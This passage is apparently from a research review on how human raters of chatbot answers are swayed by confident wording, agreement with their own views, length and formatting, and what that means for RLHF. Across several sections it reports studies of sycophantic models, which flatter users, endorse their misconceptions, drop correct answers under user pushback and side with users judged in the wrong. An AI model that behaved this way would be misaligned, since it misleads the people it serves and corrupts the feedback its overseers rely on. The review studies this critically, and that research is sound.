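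Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). These correlations don't establish causation, since good answers may just sound more assertive. The wording of the question probably also inflated the assertiveness correlation. Raters were asked, under the heading "Persuasiveness", how assertive and persuasive the answer was, and they are likely to think an answer is good if they find it persuasive.

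The evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive comes from comparing models within the same data. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at a given quality score. Cohere's Command 52B, tuned on preference scores by a different method, was less assertive at a given score. The two models differ in size, maker and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. It does show that an answer can score well while sounding less sure.

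### The confidence people attribute to a machine

Hosking and colleagues changed the wording of answers, but people also seem to attribute more confidence to machines than to humans when there are no words at all. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) found this in seven preregistered experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and after each choice rated how confident the other had seemed, from 0 to 100. The same rules generated the choices and response times of both, so their performance was matched. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average, compared with 46 for the person. They also said they trusted the robot more.

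Participants saw more confidence in faster choices, correct choices and, when the choice was correct, easier ones, much as people's own confidence varies. (With chatbots, people may also read a delay as a sign of careful thought.) But they saw more confidence in the machine than in a person who behaved the same way. This difference also appeared when Colombatto and Fleming called the agent a "computer algorithm", and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population. In another experiment, participants who could change their first choice took advice from the algorithm more readily than from a person. The difference in perceived confidence disappeared, or nearly did, when the task was to name the emotion on a face, which many people may think machines do badly.

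The final experiment tested whether beliefs about ability cause the effect. Participants first watched two algorithms and received feedback, with one algorithm right 54 percent of the time and the other 79 percent. Both were then right 65 percent of the time, and participants received no more feedback. They still saw more confidence in the algorithm that had done better at the start.

Raters usually know that the answers come from AI. If they also believe that AI is generally accurate, a plain sentence may sound surer to them than the same sentence from a stranger. This effect should cancel out in a pairwise comparison, since AI wrote both answers, but in a verdict task it could lower the rater's criterion for saying "correct". This is an extrapolation, because the agents in these experiments made simple choices and wrote nothing, and a written answer gives the reader many other signs of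 confidence.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities are a kind of confidence that readers normally cannot see, and they give some indication of whether the model's choice is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares them with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and judged the probability that it was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and the researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its own answer being true. They chose questions to cover the whole range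 of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated judge who is 80 percent sure is right about 80 percent of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.10, while people reading its explanations had an error of 0.26, mainly because they overestimated how often the model was right. For PaLM2 the figures were 0.15 and 0.29. For GPT-4o's trivia answers they were much closer, at 0.14 and 0.17.

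The other measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures sensitivity, and guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People scored about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did no better at judging the answers.

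In a further experiment, explanations began by stating that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. They came in three lengths: a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation of 24 to 34 words and a long one of 64 to 115. Participants' confidence closely followed the stated level of certainty and also rose with length. The extra length made participants readier to judge an answer correct, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference too small to suggest that either was better.

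Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence. They reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match. In these, AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM2 and from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-4o, and calibration improved for all three. The researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which somewhat inflates these results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

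Another problem is that models told to explain why they were unsure sometimes changed their reasons as well as their tone. In one example about colliding carts, the short unsure version ended by endorsing a different option. Participants may therefore have reacted to bad arguments as well as hedges. A smaller experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their original explanations in a more or less sure tone, and the results were similar.

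Matching the wording did not help participants answer the questions themselves. In the main experiments they agreed with the model in 82 percent of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. They could better tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. This matters less for raters, who only have to judge the answer.

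Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their own probabilities warrant, but they tested neither. People may have preferred detailed, convincing explanations during RLHF, or a model that has given an answer may then produce the text most consistent with it, which tends to support the answer. The three models they studied are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but people's reactions to "I am sure" have probably changed less.

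### Confidence labels on good and bad advice

Some AI systems state how confident they are in their advice. In an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people each solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answers. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles. On 8 puzzles the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, so it was either right and highly confident or wrong and slightly confident. On 7 it was either right and slightly confident or wrong and highly confident, and on the other 5 it was moderately confident.

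The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the confidence fitted, and by 2 points where it did not. Fregosi and colleagues also calculated an index comparing how often people who had been right switched to wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice sounded highly confident and 0.14 when it sounded only slightly confident.

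Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have partly sensed when the confidence was misplaced, but the results can be explained without this. People who simply follow advice that sounds sure and ignore advice that doesn't will gain when the confidence matches the advice's accuracy and lose when it doesn't. Participants rated the advice only slightly more useful when the confidence matched (2.21 against 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 4), whereas they rated highly confident advice 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. Another weakness is that everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

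Wrong advice did the least damage when the AI was moderately confident, with an index of 0.07. Fregosi and colleagues did not measure reasoning ability or thinking style, so we cannot tell from their average result who was more careful. Reflective people may trust moderate confidence more because a source that is always certain seems careless to them.

In an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's answers. This can happen when the AI's advice is better than people's own judgment but they give it too little weight, because the exaggerated confidence leads them to rely on it more. The same exaggeration would be harmful for raters, because their job is to notice when the answer is wrong.

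### A study in which people resisted the surer verdicts

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, report what looks like the reverse of the confidence heuristic. Their 373 participants read statements about events such as a car accident or a missed deadline and judged whether each was true or a lie. Beside each statement they saw the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector, which they understood to be right either 54 or 89 percent of the time. The AI's verdicts and the participants' answers were both given on a scale from −50 (surely a lie) to +50 (surely true). The more confident the AI's verdict was, the further participants' answers were from it, especially when the verdict was that the statement was a lie.

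Part of this result may come from the scale. A participant who always moves 60 percent of the way from the midpoint to the AI's verdict would answer −6 when the verdict is −10, a distance of 4, and −27 when it is −45, a distance of 18. The distance grows more than fourfold, even though the participant gives the AI the same weight both times and gives a surer answer when the AI does. Participants made no estimate before they saw the verdict, so the researchers could not calculate the weight of advice in the usual way.

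The scale cannot explain everything, though. When Loconte and colleagues looked only at the size of the distance, it grew with the AI's confidence for verdicts of "lie" but not for verdicts of "true". People do seem to have been reluctant to accept confident accusations. On average they moved 19 points towards "true" after a verdict of "lie", but only 5 points towards "lie" after a verdict of "true". Loconte and colleagues point to a general tendency to assume that people are honest, and to the social cost of calling someone a liar. Neither has a clear parallel in rating AI answers, because marking an answer as incorrect accuses nobody, and the tendency to assume honesty, if it extends to AI, would favour accepting the answer.

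Participants also lost accuracy by relying on their own judgment. With the more accurate detector, their AUC was 0.76, while the detector alone reached 0.90. They followed it more than the inaccurate one, but not nearly enough. This counts against any claim that people always defer to a machine that sounds sure. People may keep their own view when it is strong, as most people's is about whether others are telling the truth. They have weaker views on questions such as the molecular weight of air.

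### What raters do with a hedge

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as the "I think" in Answer A. In Hosking and colleagues' data, answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores, and some of them deserved it. Refusals rose from 3.5 percent to 24 percent under that instruction, and one model, asked for a sloe gin recipe, said it did not know and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Hedged answers can therefore be less useful, and a rater who marks one down may be judging its content correctly.

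Raters can also mark down a correct answer because it is hedged. When the simulated AI in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles gave correct advice but expressed only slight confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it. The index for this mistake, which compares how often people rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it, was 5.96 for slightly confident advice and 0.53 for highly confident advice. Answer A has this problem because it words a correct conclusion doubtfully, and the rater cannot tell that the doubt was unnecessary.

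Hedges are still worth heeding. In the invented example, the model hedged in 5 percent of its right answers and 10 percent of its wrong ones, so a hedge has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the probability that the answer is right from 0.60 to 0.43. A sure tone raises it only from 0.60 to 0.61. The hedge changes the probability more because the model rarely hedges and is twice as likely to hedge on a wrong answer as on a right one. However, it hedges in only 7 of every 100 answers, so most of its wrong answers come without a hedge.

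Training on votes could make hedges even rarer. Suppose raters penalise hedges wherever they occur, and RLHF reduces them until they appear in only 1 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones. A hedge would be as informative as before, with the same likelihood ratio of 0.5, but fewer than 2 answers in 100 would contain one. The likelihood ratio of a sure tone would fall to about 1.01, so it would barely help raters judge whether an answer is right.

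## When an answer that agrees with the rater seems better

Answer B on humid air also matches the common belief that damp air is heavy. A rater who shares this belief may take the match as a sign that the answer is right. This is reasonable for raters whose beliefs are mostly true, but it fails on questions that most people get wrong. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate evidence more highly when it supports their views. It is less clear how much raters of AI answers do this. Large collections of votes show only a weak preference for answers that agree with the rater, but people who ask a chatbot about their own lives clearly rate it higher when it takes their side.

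### What an answer can agree with

An answer can match a rater's factual belief, as Answer B often will, or an opinion on a question where no answer is simply correct, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. It can also approve of the rater as a person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy and point out that it sometimes involves contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts their statement but flatters them.

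Whether the rater has made a mistake depends on the kind of agreement. Preferring a false answer because it matches a belief is an error. Preferring the answer that takes one's own side on a political question is only a preference, like preferring the clearer answer. When an answer approves of the user's behavior, there is usually no fact to check it against, but preferring it can still be hard to defend, for instance when nearly every outsider thinks the user behaved badly.

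Agreeing with the user is different from agreeing with the rater, because a paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question. Suppose a user writes, "Humid air is heavier, isn't it?" and the chatbot says yes. A rater who believes the same will find the answer correct, while one who knows that humid air is lighter will see that the chatbot went along with a mistake to please the user. A rater with no view might go either way, and might even give the answer credit for being polite to the user. On compar:IA, the visitor who asks the question also casts the vote, so the user and the rater are the same person.

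### Judging evidence by its conclusion

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment on how beliefs affect the judgment of evidence. Half of the 48 undergraduates in the experiment supported capital punishment and thought it deterred murder, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a real difference in quality between the methods could not explain the students' ratings of the studies.

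Students on both sides rated the study that supported their view as better conducted and more convincing. They also said that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their opinions. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this strengthening when they measured attitudes before and after the reading instead of asking people how much they had changed. The biased ratings of quality have been easier to reproduce.

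Scientific training does not remove the bias. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, led science graduate students to hold weak or strong beliefs about invented scientific questions, then had them judge research reports. The students rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better, and the difference was larger when the beliefs were strong. In a second experiment, parapsychologists and sceptics judged reports about extrasensory perception, and agreement again raised the ratings. In both experiments, the effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly.

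This last result suggests that raters are more open to bias when they give one overall score than when they answer narrow questions. Applying it to AI answers is an extrapolation, because Koehler's participants could examine a described method, while a rater of AI answers often sees only a claim and some reasons. Prior belief may have more influence when raters have less to examine. It may also have more influence when they have less time, since people are more likely to accept believable conclusions when they reason against a short deadline.

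### When agreement is good evidence

Koehler also argued that the scientists in his study may have been partly justified. If someone has good reasons for a belief, a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake than one that confirms it. Lord, Ross and Lepper also thought it reasonable to be more critical of a surprising result, but not to then use the discounted evidence to become surer of the original belief.

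The same defence applies to raters, because an AI's agreement with a rater can be useful evidence that its answer is right. Suppose that an AI gets 80 percent of two-answer questions right, that a rater working alone gets 70 percent right, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 56 (0.8 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 6 (0.2 × 0.3). They therefore agree on 62 questions, and the AI is right on 56 of those, or 90 percent. They disagree on the other 38, and the AI is right on 24 of those (0.8 × 0.3), or 63 percent.

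Now suppose that the questions resemble the one about humid air, and that the rater is right on only 30 percent of them. The two figures swap, so the AI is right 63 percent of the time when the rater agrees with it and 90 percent of the time when the rater disagrees. A rater who trusts agreement will then be more confident in the answers that are less likely to be right. If the rater is right half the time, the AI is right on 80 percent of the questions whether or not the rater agrees.

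Even the better rater can rely too much on agreement. An answer that this rater disagrees with still has a 63 percent chance of being right. If the rater marks all 38 such answers as incorrect, 14 of those verdicts are right and 24 reject a correct answer. Across all the answers, the rater's verdicts are then right 70 percent of the time, which is the rater's own accuracy, so reading the AI's answers has added nothing. Accepting every answer would make 80 percent of the verdicts right but catch no errors. For a rater who judges only by agreement, the false positive rate is the chance of making the same mistake as the AI, which is 30 percent for the better rater and 70 percent for the one the questions mislead.

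The calculation depends on the AI's errors being independent of the rater's. One reason to doubt this is that models learn from text that people wrote, including their misconceptions. Suppose the AI is still right on 80 percent of questions and the rater on 70 percent, but both are wrong on 15 questions in 100 instead of 6. They now agree on 80 questions, and the AI is right on 65 of them. Agreement raises the chance that the AI is right only from 80 to 81 percent.

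The other reason is that a model may change its answer to suit the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this in five assistants of the time. When users added that they thought the answer was some incorrect option "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell, by as much as 27 percent for one model. Suppose the AI in the example sees the rater's view first and adopts it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It now agrees on 81 questions and is right on 63 of them, or 78 percent. Its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than its unprompted answer, which was right 80 percent of the time.

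### What the votes reward

These examples explain why agreement might mislead raters, but not how much weight raters give it. Sharma and colleagues looked for the answer in hh-rlhf, a set of paired answers with human choices that the AI company Anthropic collected to train its models. They took 15,000 pairs in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer, and had the language model GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the choice from the features:

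P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the learned weight for that feature. On pairs held back from training, the formula predicted the choice 71.3 percent of the time, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. But no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer with one advantage of that size would win about 56 percent of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer, and an answer with two would win about 62 percent.

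The analysis treats all agreement alike, although agreeing with a user who is right is appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to find the claims that users made, label each one as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rate each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). A related yes-or-no measure of whether the answer agreed inappropriately matched human labels in about 92 percent of cases. They applied the scale to three collections of votes.

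| Dataset | Who chose | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own questions | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site much like compar:IA, and about 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. Their disagreement with Sharma and colleagues is smaller than it sounds, because the effect in the earlier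 study was also modest.

The breakdown by type of claim is harder to reconcile with the reassuring conclusion. When the user had made a true factual claim, raters often preferred agreeable answers, with a gap between the "more" and "less" columns of about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF and 23 points in Chatbot Arena, the largest reported for any type of claim. For the same claims, Community Alignment had a gap of 2 points in the other direction. Arena voters also favored agreement more when the stakes were high (a gap of 16 points, against 8 when they were low), whereas the crowd workers favored it less (3 points, against 13).

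People may reward unwarranted agreement mainly when the claim is their own. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, while the crowd workers only pretend to have written the messages. The comparison can't establish this, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. The breakdown also lacks margins of error, and some categories may contain only a little over a hundred cases.

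Agreement can cause problems in training even when the user is right. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the votes.

### Corrections against convincing errors

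A vote dataset contains whatever answers the models happened to produce. Sharma and colleagues also ran a harder test that compared well-written answers endorsing a mistake with corrections. They collected 266 common misconceptions. About half came from a published set of trick questions and a podcast about bad health advice, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed with the user, another said only that the user was wrong, and a third explained why. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a preference model to choose the best.

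The model that scored answers during the training of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored an answer that agreed with a misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure probably overstates how much the model favored agreement, since the correction was also short and unexplained.

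Five crowd workers without internet access then judged each pair, choosing between the agreeing answer and the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no claim of their own to defend, and the experiment mainly tests whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood. But the misconceptions were common, so some workers must have held them, and the experiment did not measure what they believed beforehand. It therefore can't separate raters who were persuaded by the writing from those who already agreed with it.

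The researchers expected outsiders' votes to be more reliable. That seems right when the outsider has no view on the question. But an outsider offers little protection when they are likely to share the user's mistake, as on the question about humid air.

Errors in the scoring model affected which answers it selected. Sharma and colleagues again used a model prompted to agree with the user to produce 4,096 answers per misconception, and let the Claude 2 scoring model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth. Selection by the flawed scorer reduced sycophancy overall, but much less than it could have. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the actual training of Claude 2, but sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning began,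 so raters cannot have been its only cause.

### Approval of one's own conduct

Raters have the most to gain from agreement when an answer is about their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on such answers, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every dilemma, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

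Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. On a scale from 1 to 7, the estimated increases were 0.64 and 0.90 points for the imagined dilemmas and 0.46 for the live conversations. Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were about 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In the live conversations, those who received an endorsing reply saw themselves as about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends.

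Two of the experiments also tested whether something other than the endorsement produced these ratings. In one, half of the replies were warm and informal and the rest were neutral and machine-like, but the style made no significant difference to perceived quality. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants rated the supposedly human replies higher, but endorsement raised the ratings whether or not they thought a person had written the reply. Participants did not seem to notice the bias. According to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, they judged the endorsing and disapproving chatbots equally objective.

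These results apply most directly to sites where people rate answers to their own questions. A paid rater who reads about a stranger's quarrel has no self-image to protect and might well side with the forum. But participants in the first two experiments only imagined the quarrel was theirs and still rated the endorsing reply higher, which suggests that asking paid raters to take the user's role may introduce some of the same bias.

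People also build agreement into rating instructions without meaning to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for 20 attractive qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. An AI judge then used the guides to train a small model. For all 20 qualities, training towards the quality produced more inappropriate agreement than training towards its opposite, averaging 39.9 percent compared with 36.9 percent. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is. A human rater told to reward "supportive" answers could read the word the same way.

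### An assistant that holds its ground

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined how ratings change when an assistant is built to resist agreement. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy and independent judgment first while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic version was told to look for reasons the user might be right and to disagree very gently. The hard-sycophantic version was told to put agreement above accuracy. The baseline version had no special instructions.

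The four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test, between 53 and 54 percent. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9 percent accuracy, the baseline with 59.6, the soft-sycophantic version with 44.7 and the hard-sycophantic version with 8.7.

Two hundred people then used one of the versions to discuss content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics, and afterwards rated it from 1 to 5. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It also scored below the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added the most words when revising, but an AI grader found no detectable difference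 in the quality of the final emails.

These results don't show that the participants preferred inaccurate answers. The accuracy figures come from factual questions with a simulated opponent, while the ratings come from policy discussions in which no side was correct, so the participants never saw the objective version be right where another version was wrong. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed more than the fact that it did. Style made little difference in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which is some evidence against this explanation, but those experiments varied the warmth of a single reply, not the manner of arguing in a conversation.

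Neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the baseline. The baseline was already agreeable, matching the user's stated view on 72 to 80 percent of items in three tests where 50 percent would be neutral. Its satisfaction ratings were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a tenth or two of a point. Still, it provides no evidence that adding flattery to an ordinary assistant improves its ratings much.

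### Rewarding agreement or punishing disagreement

Raters might favour an agreeing answer because they like agreement or because they dislike being contradicted, and researchers can't tell which by comparing only two answers. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a challenging one 69 percent of the time. They might prefer agreement to a neutral answer 60 percent of the time, and a neutral answer to a challenge 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of these preferences has odds of 1.5, which multiply to 2.25, or 69 percent. But raters could just as well be indifferent between agreement and neutrality and prefer either to a challenge 69 percent of the time. A model trained on either set of votes would learn to avoid correcting people, but it would learn to flatter them only in the first case.

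Separating the two requires a neutral answer, which Cheng and colleagues did not include, partly because participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. Its neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a language model then removed any remaining validating phrases. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but rated the two almost equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

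So raters do reward agreement beyond the absence of criticism, at least when they rate how the conversation feels. This fits the results of Naveed and Fain if approval rises between a strictly neutral assistant and an ordinarily agreeable one and then levels off, but that is a guess because the two projects used different models, tasks and questions. The second pass may also have made the neutral chatbot's prose a little flat, which could explain some of its lower ratings.

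The preference also persists with repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people hold 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or use no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do harm. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with the other chatbots did. They also felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral chatbot, and this feeling grew faster, although the chatbots remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot.

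In a final experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three chatbots, without labels and in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. When the researchers asked about each, these people could apparently tell how pleasant a conversation was from how good the advice was, but a single vote does not record that difference.

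## When length, layout, citations and visible reasoning look like care

Answer B on humid air is about three times as long as Answer A and gives more reasons, so a rater may think more work went into it. Psychologists use the term "effort heuristic" for people's tendency to judge something as good because it seems to have taken a lot of work. Like polish and a sure tone, apparent effort is a better sign of quality in human writing than in a language model's, because a model can produce length, layout and citations within seconds, whether or not the answer is right.

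Studies suggest that people favor AI answers that appear to have taken effort, but less consistently than the theory implies. Longer answers and those with bold text get somewhat more votes, though part of that advantage may be deserved. Members of the public have favored answers with citations that did not support the text, while researchers have not. Showing people a model's reasoning makes them more likely to agree with the model. A short wait can make an answer seem more thoughtful, but can also make a machine seem less accurate.

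### Paintings, poems and hours of work

Justin Kruger and colleagues proposed the effort heuristic in 2004. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes one of their experiments, in which participants rated two paintings by the same artist. Kruger and colleagues told them that one had taken 4 hours and the other more than four times as long, and swapped the times for half of the participants. People rated whichever painting had supposedly taken longer as better. In another experiment, one group was told that a poem had taken much longer to write than the other group was told. A third used a suit of armour, and the stated effort mattered more when the object's quality was hard to make out. This result is the most relevant to raters, who often cannot tell whether an answer is right.

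The evidence for the effort heuristic is weaker than its fame suggests. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. They found the effect again for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. FORRT's replication database accordingly lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The effort heuristic*.

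One possible reason for the difference is that participants who rated the paintings saw both times, while each person who read the poem was told only one. Few people know whether 18 hours is long for a poem unless they can compare it with another time, such as 4 hours. If this is right, apparent effort should matter more in a pairwise comparison, where people see a long answer beside a short one, than in a verdict task. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

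### The number of reasons

Answer B offers several reasons, and their number alone may persuade people. Chaiken's experiment left that possibility open. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested it by varying both the number and the quality of arguments. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, in favor of a compulsory exam. As in the 1981 experiment, only some of the students expected the exam to affect them.

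Students whom the exam would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students whom it would affect responded to the arguments' content, so nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, and nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

A rater with little at stake may therefore credit Answer B for giving three or four reasons without examining any of them. A rater who examines the reasons might mark the answer down, but only if they can see what is wrong with them. For example, a muggy day feels thick because sweat evaporates slowly, so that feeling isn't evidence about the air's density. The students, however, were judging a proposal, not whether a statement was true.

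### Length and bold text in French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 French-language votes involving 116 models on compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. About 11 percent of the conversations continued after the vote, so they reconstructed the text each visitor could see when voting. They then estimated how strongly each feature of an answer's presentation was associated with winning, after controlling for which model wrote it.

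The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. For bold text, the odds are 19 percent higher, so if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text wins about 54 times in 100.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting considered | With length and language considered too |
|---|---|---|---|
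| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headings is usually longer and usually has lists and bold text too, so an analysis of headings alone also credits them with the effects of those other features. For the same reason, Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any figure as the effect of adding the corresponding feature to an answer.

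Greater length was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds of winning after controlling for everything else, or about 52 wins in 100. The three readability formulas showed no clear additional association. This is weak evidence against an effect of processing fluency, because such formulas rely on features like word and sentence length, and two of the three were designed for English. They would not capture Answer B's small steps or Answer A's omission of the fact about gas volumes.

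The language feature most strongly linked to winning was varied wording, which few readers would notice. Answers that repeated fewer words within any stretch of 50 had 16.8 percent higher odds of winning. Varied wording might reflect better writing, or just more technical terms and more specific content.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. Among visitors who voted after one question, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning the vote, compared with 3.1 percent among those who had asked at least two. The figure for varied wording barely differed between the two groups. Visitors who continue a conversation see how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions, so they may rely less on visible cues. However, visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in patience or in what they ask.

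Bold text had an advantage in every subject that Zilinskas and colleagues examined, from 15 percent in education to 64 percent in politics and government, though the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise. By task, the advantage was large for advice and summaries. It was negative for translation, though not reliably so, which makes sense because emphasis adds little to a translation.

### Whether better answers are longer and better organised

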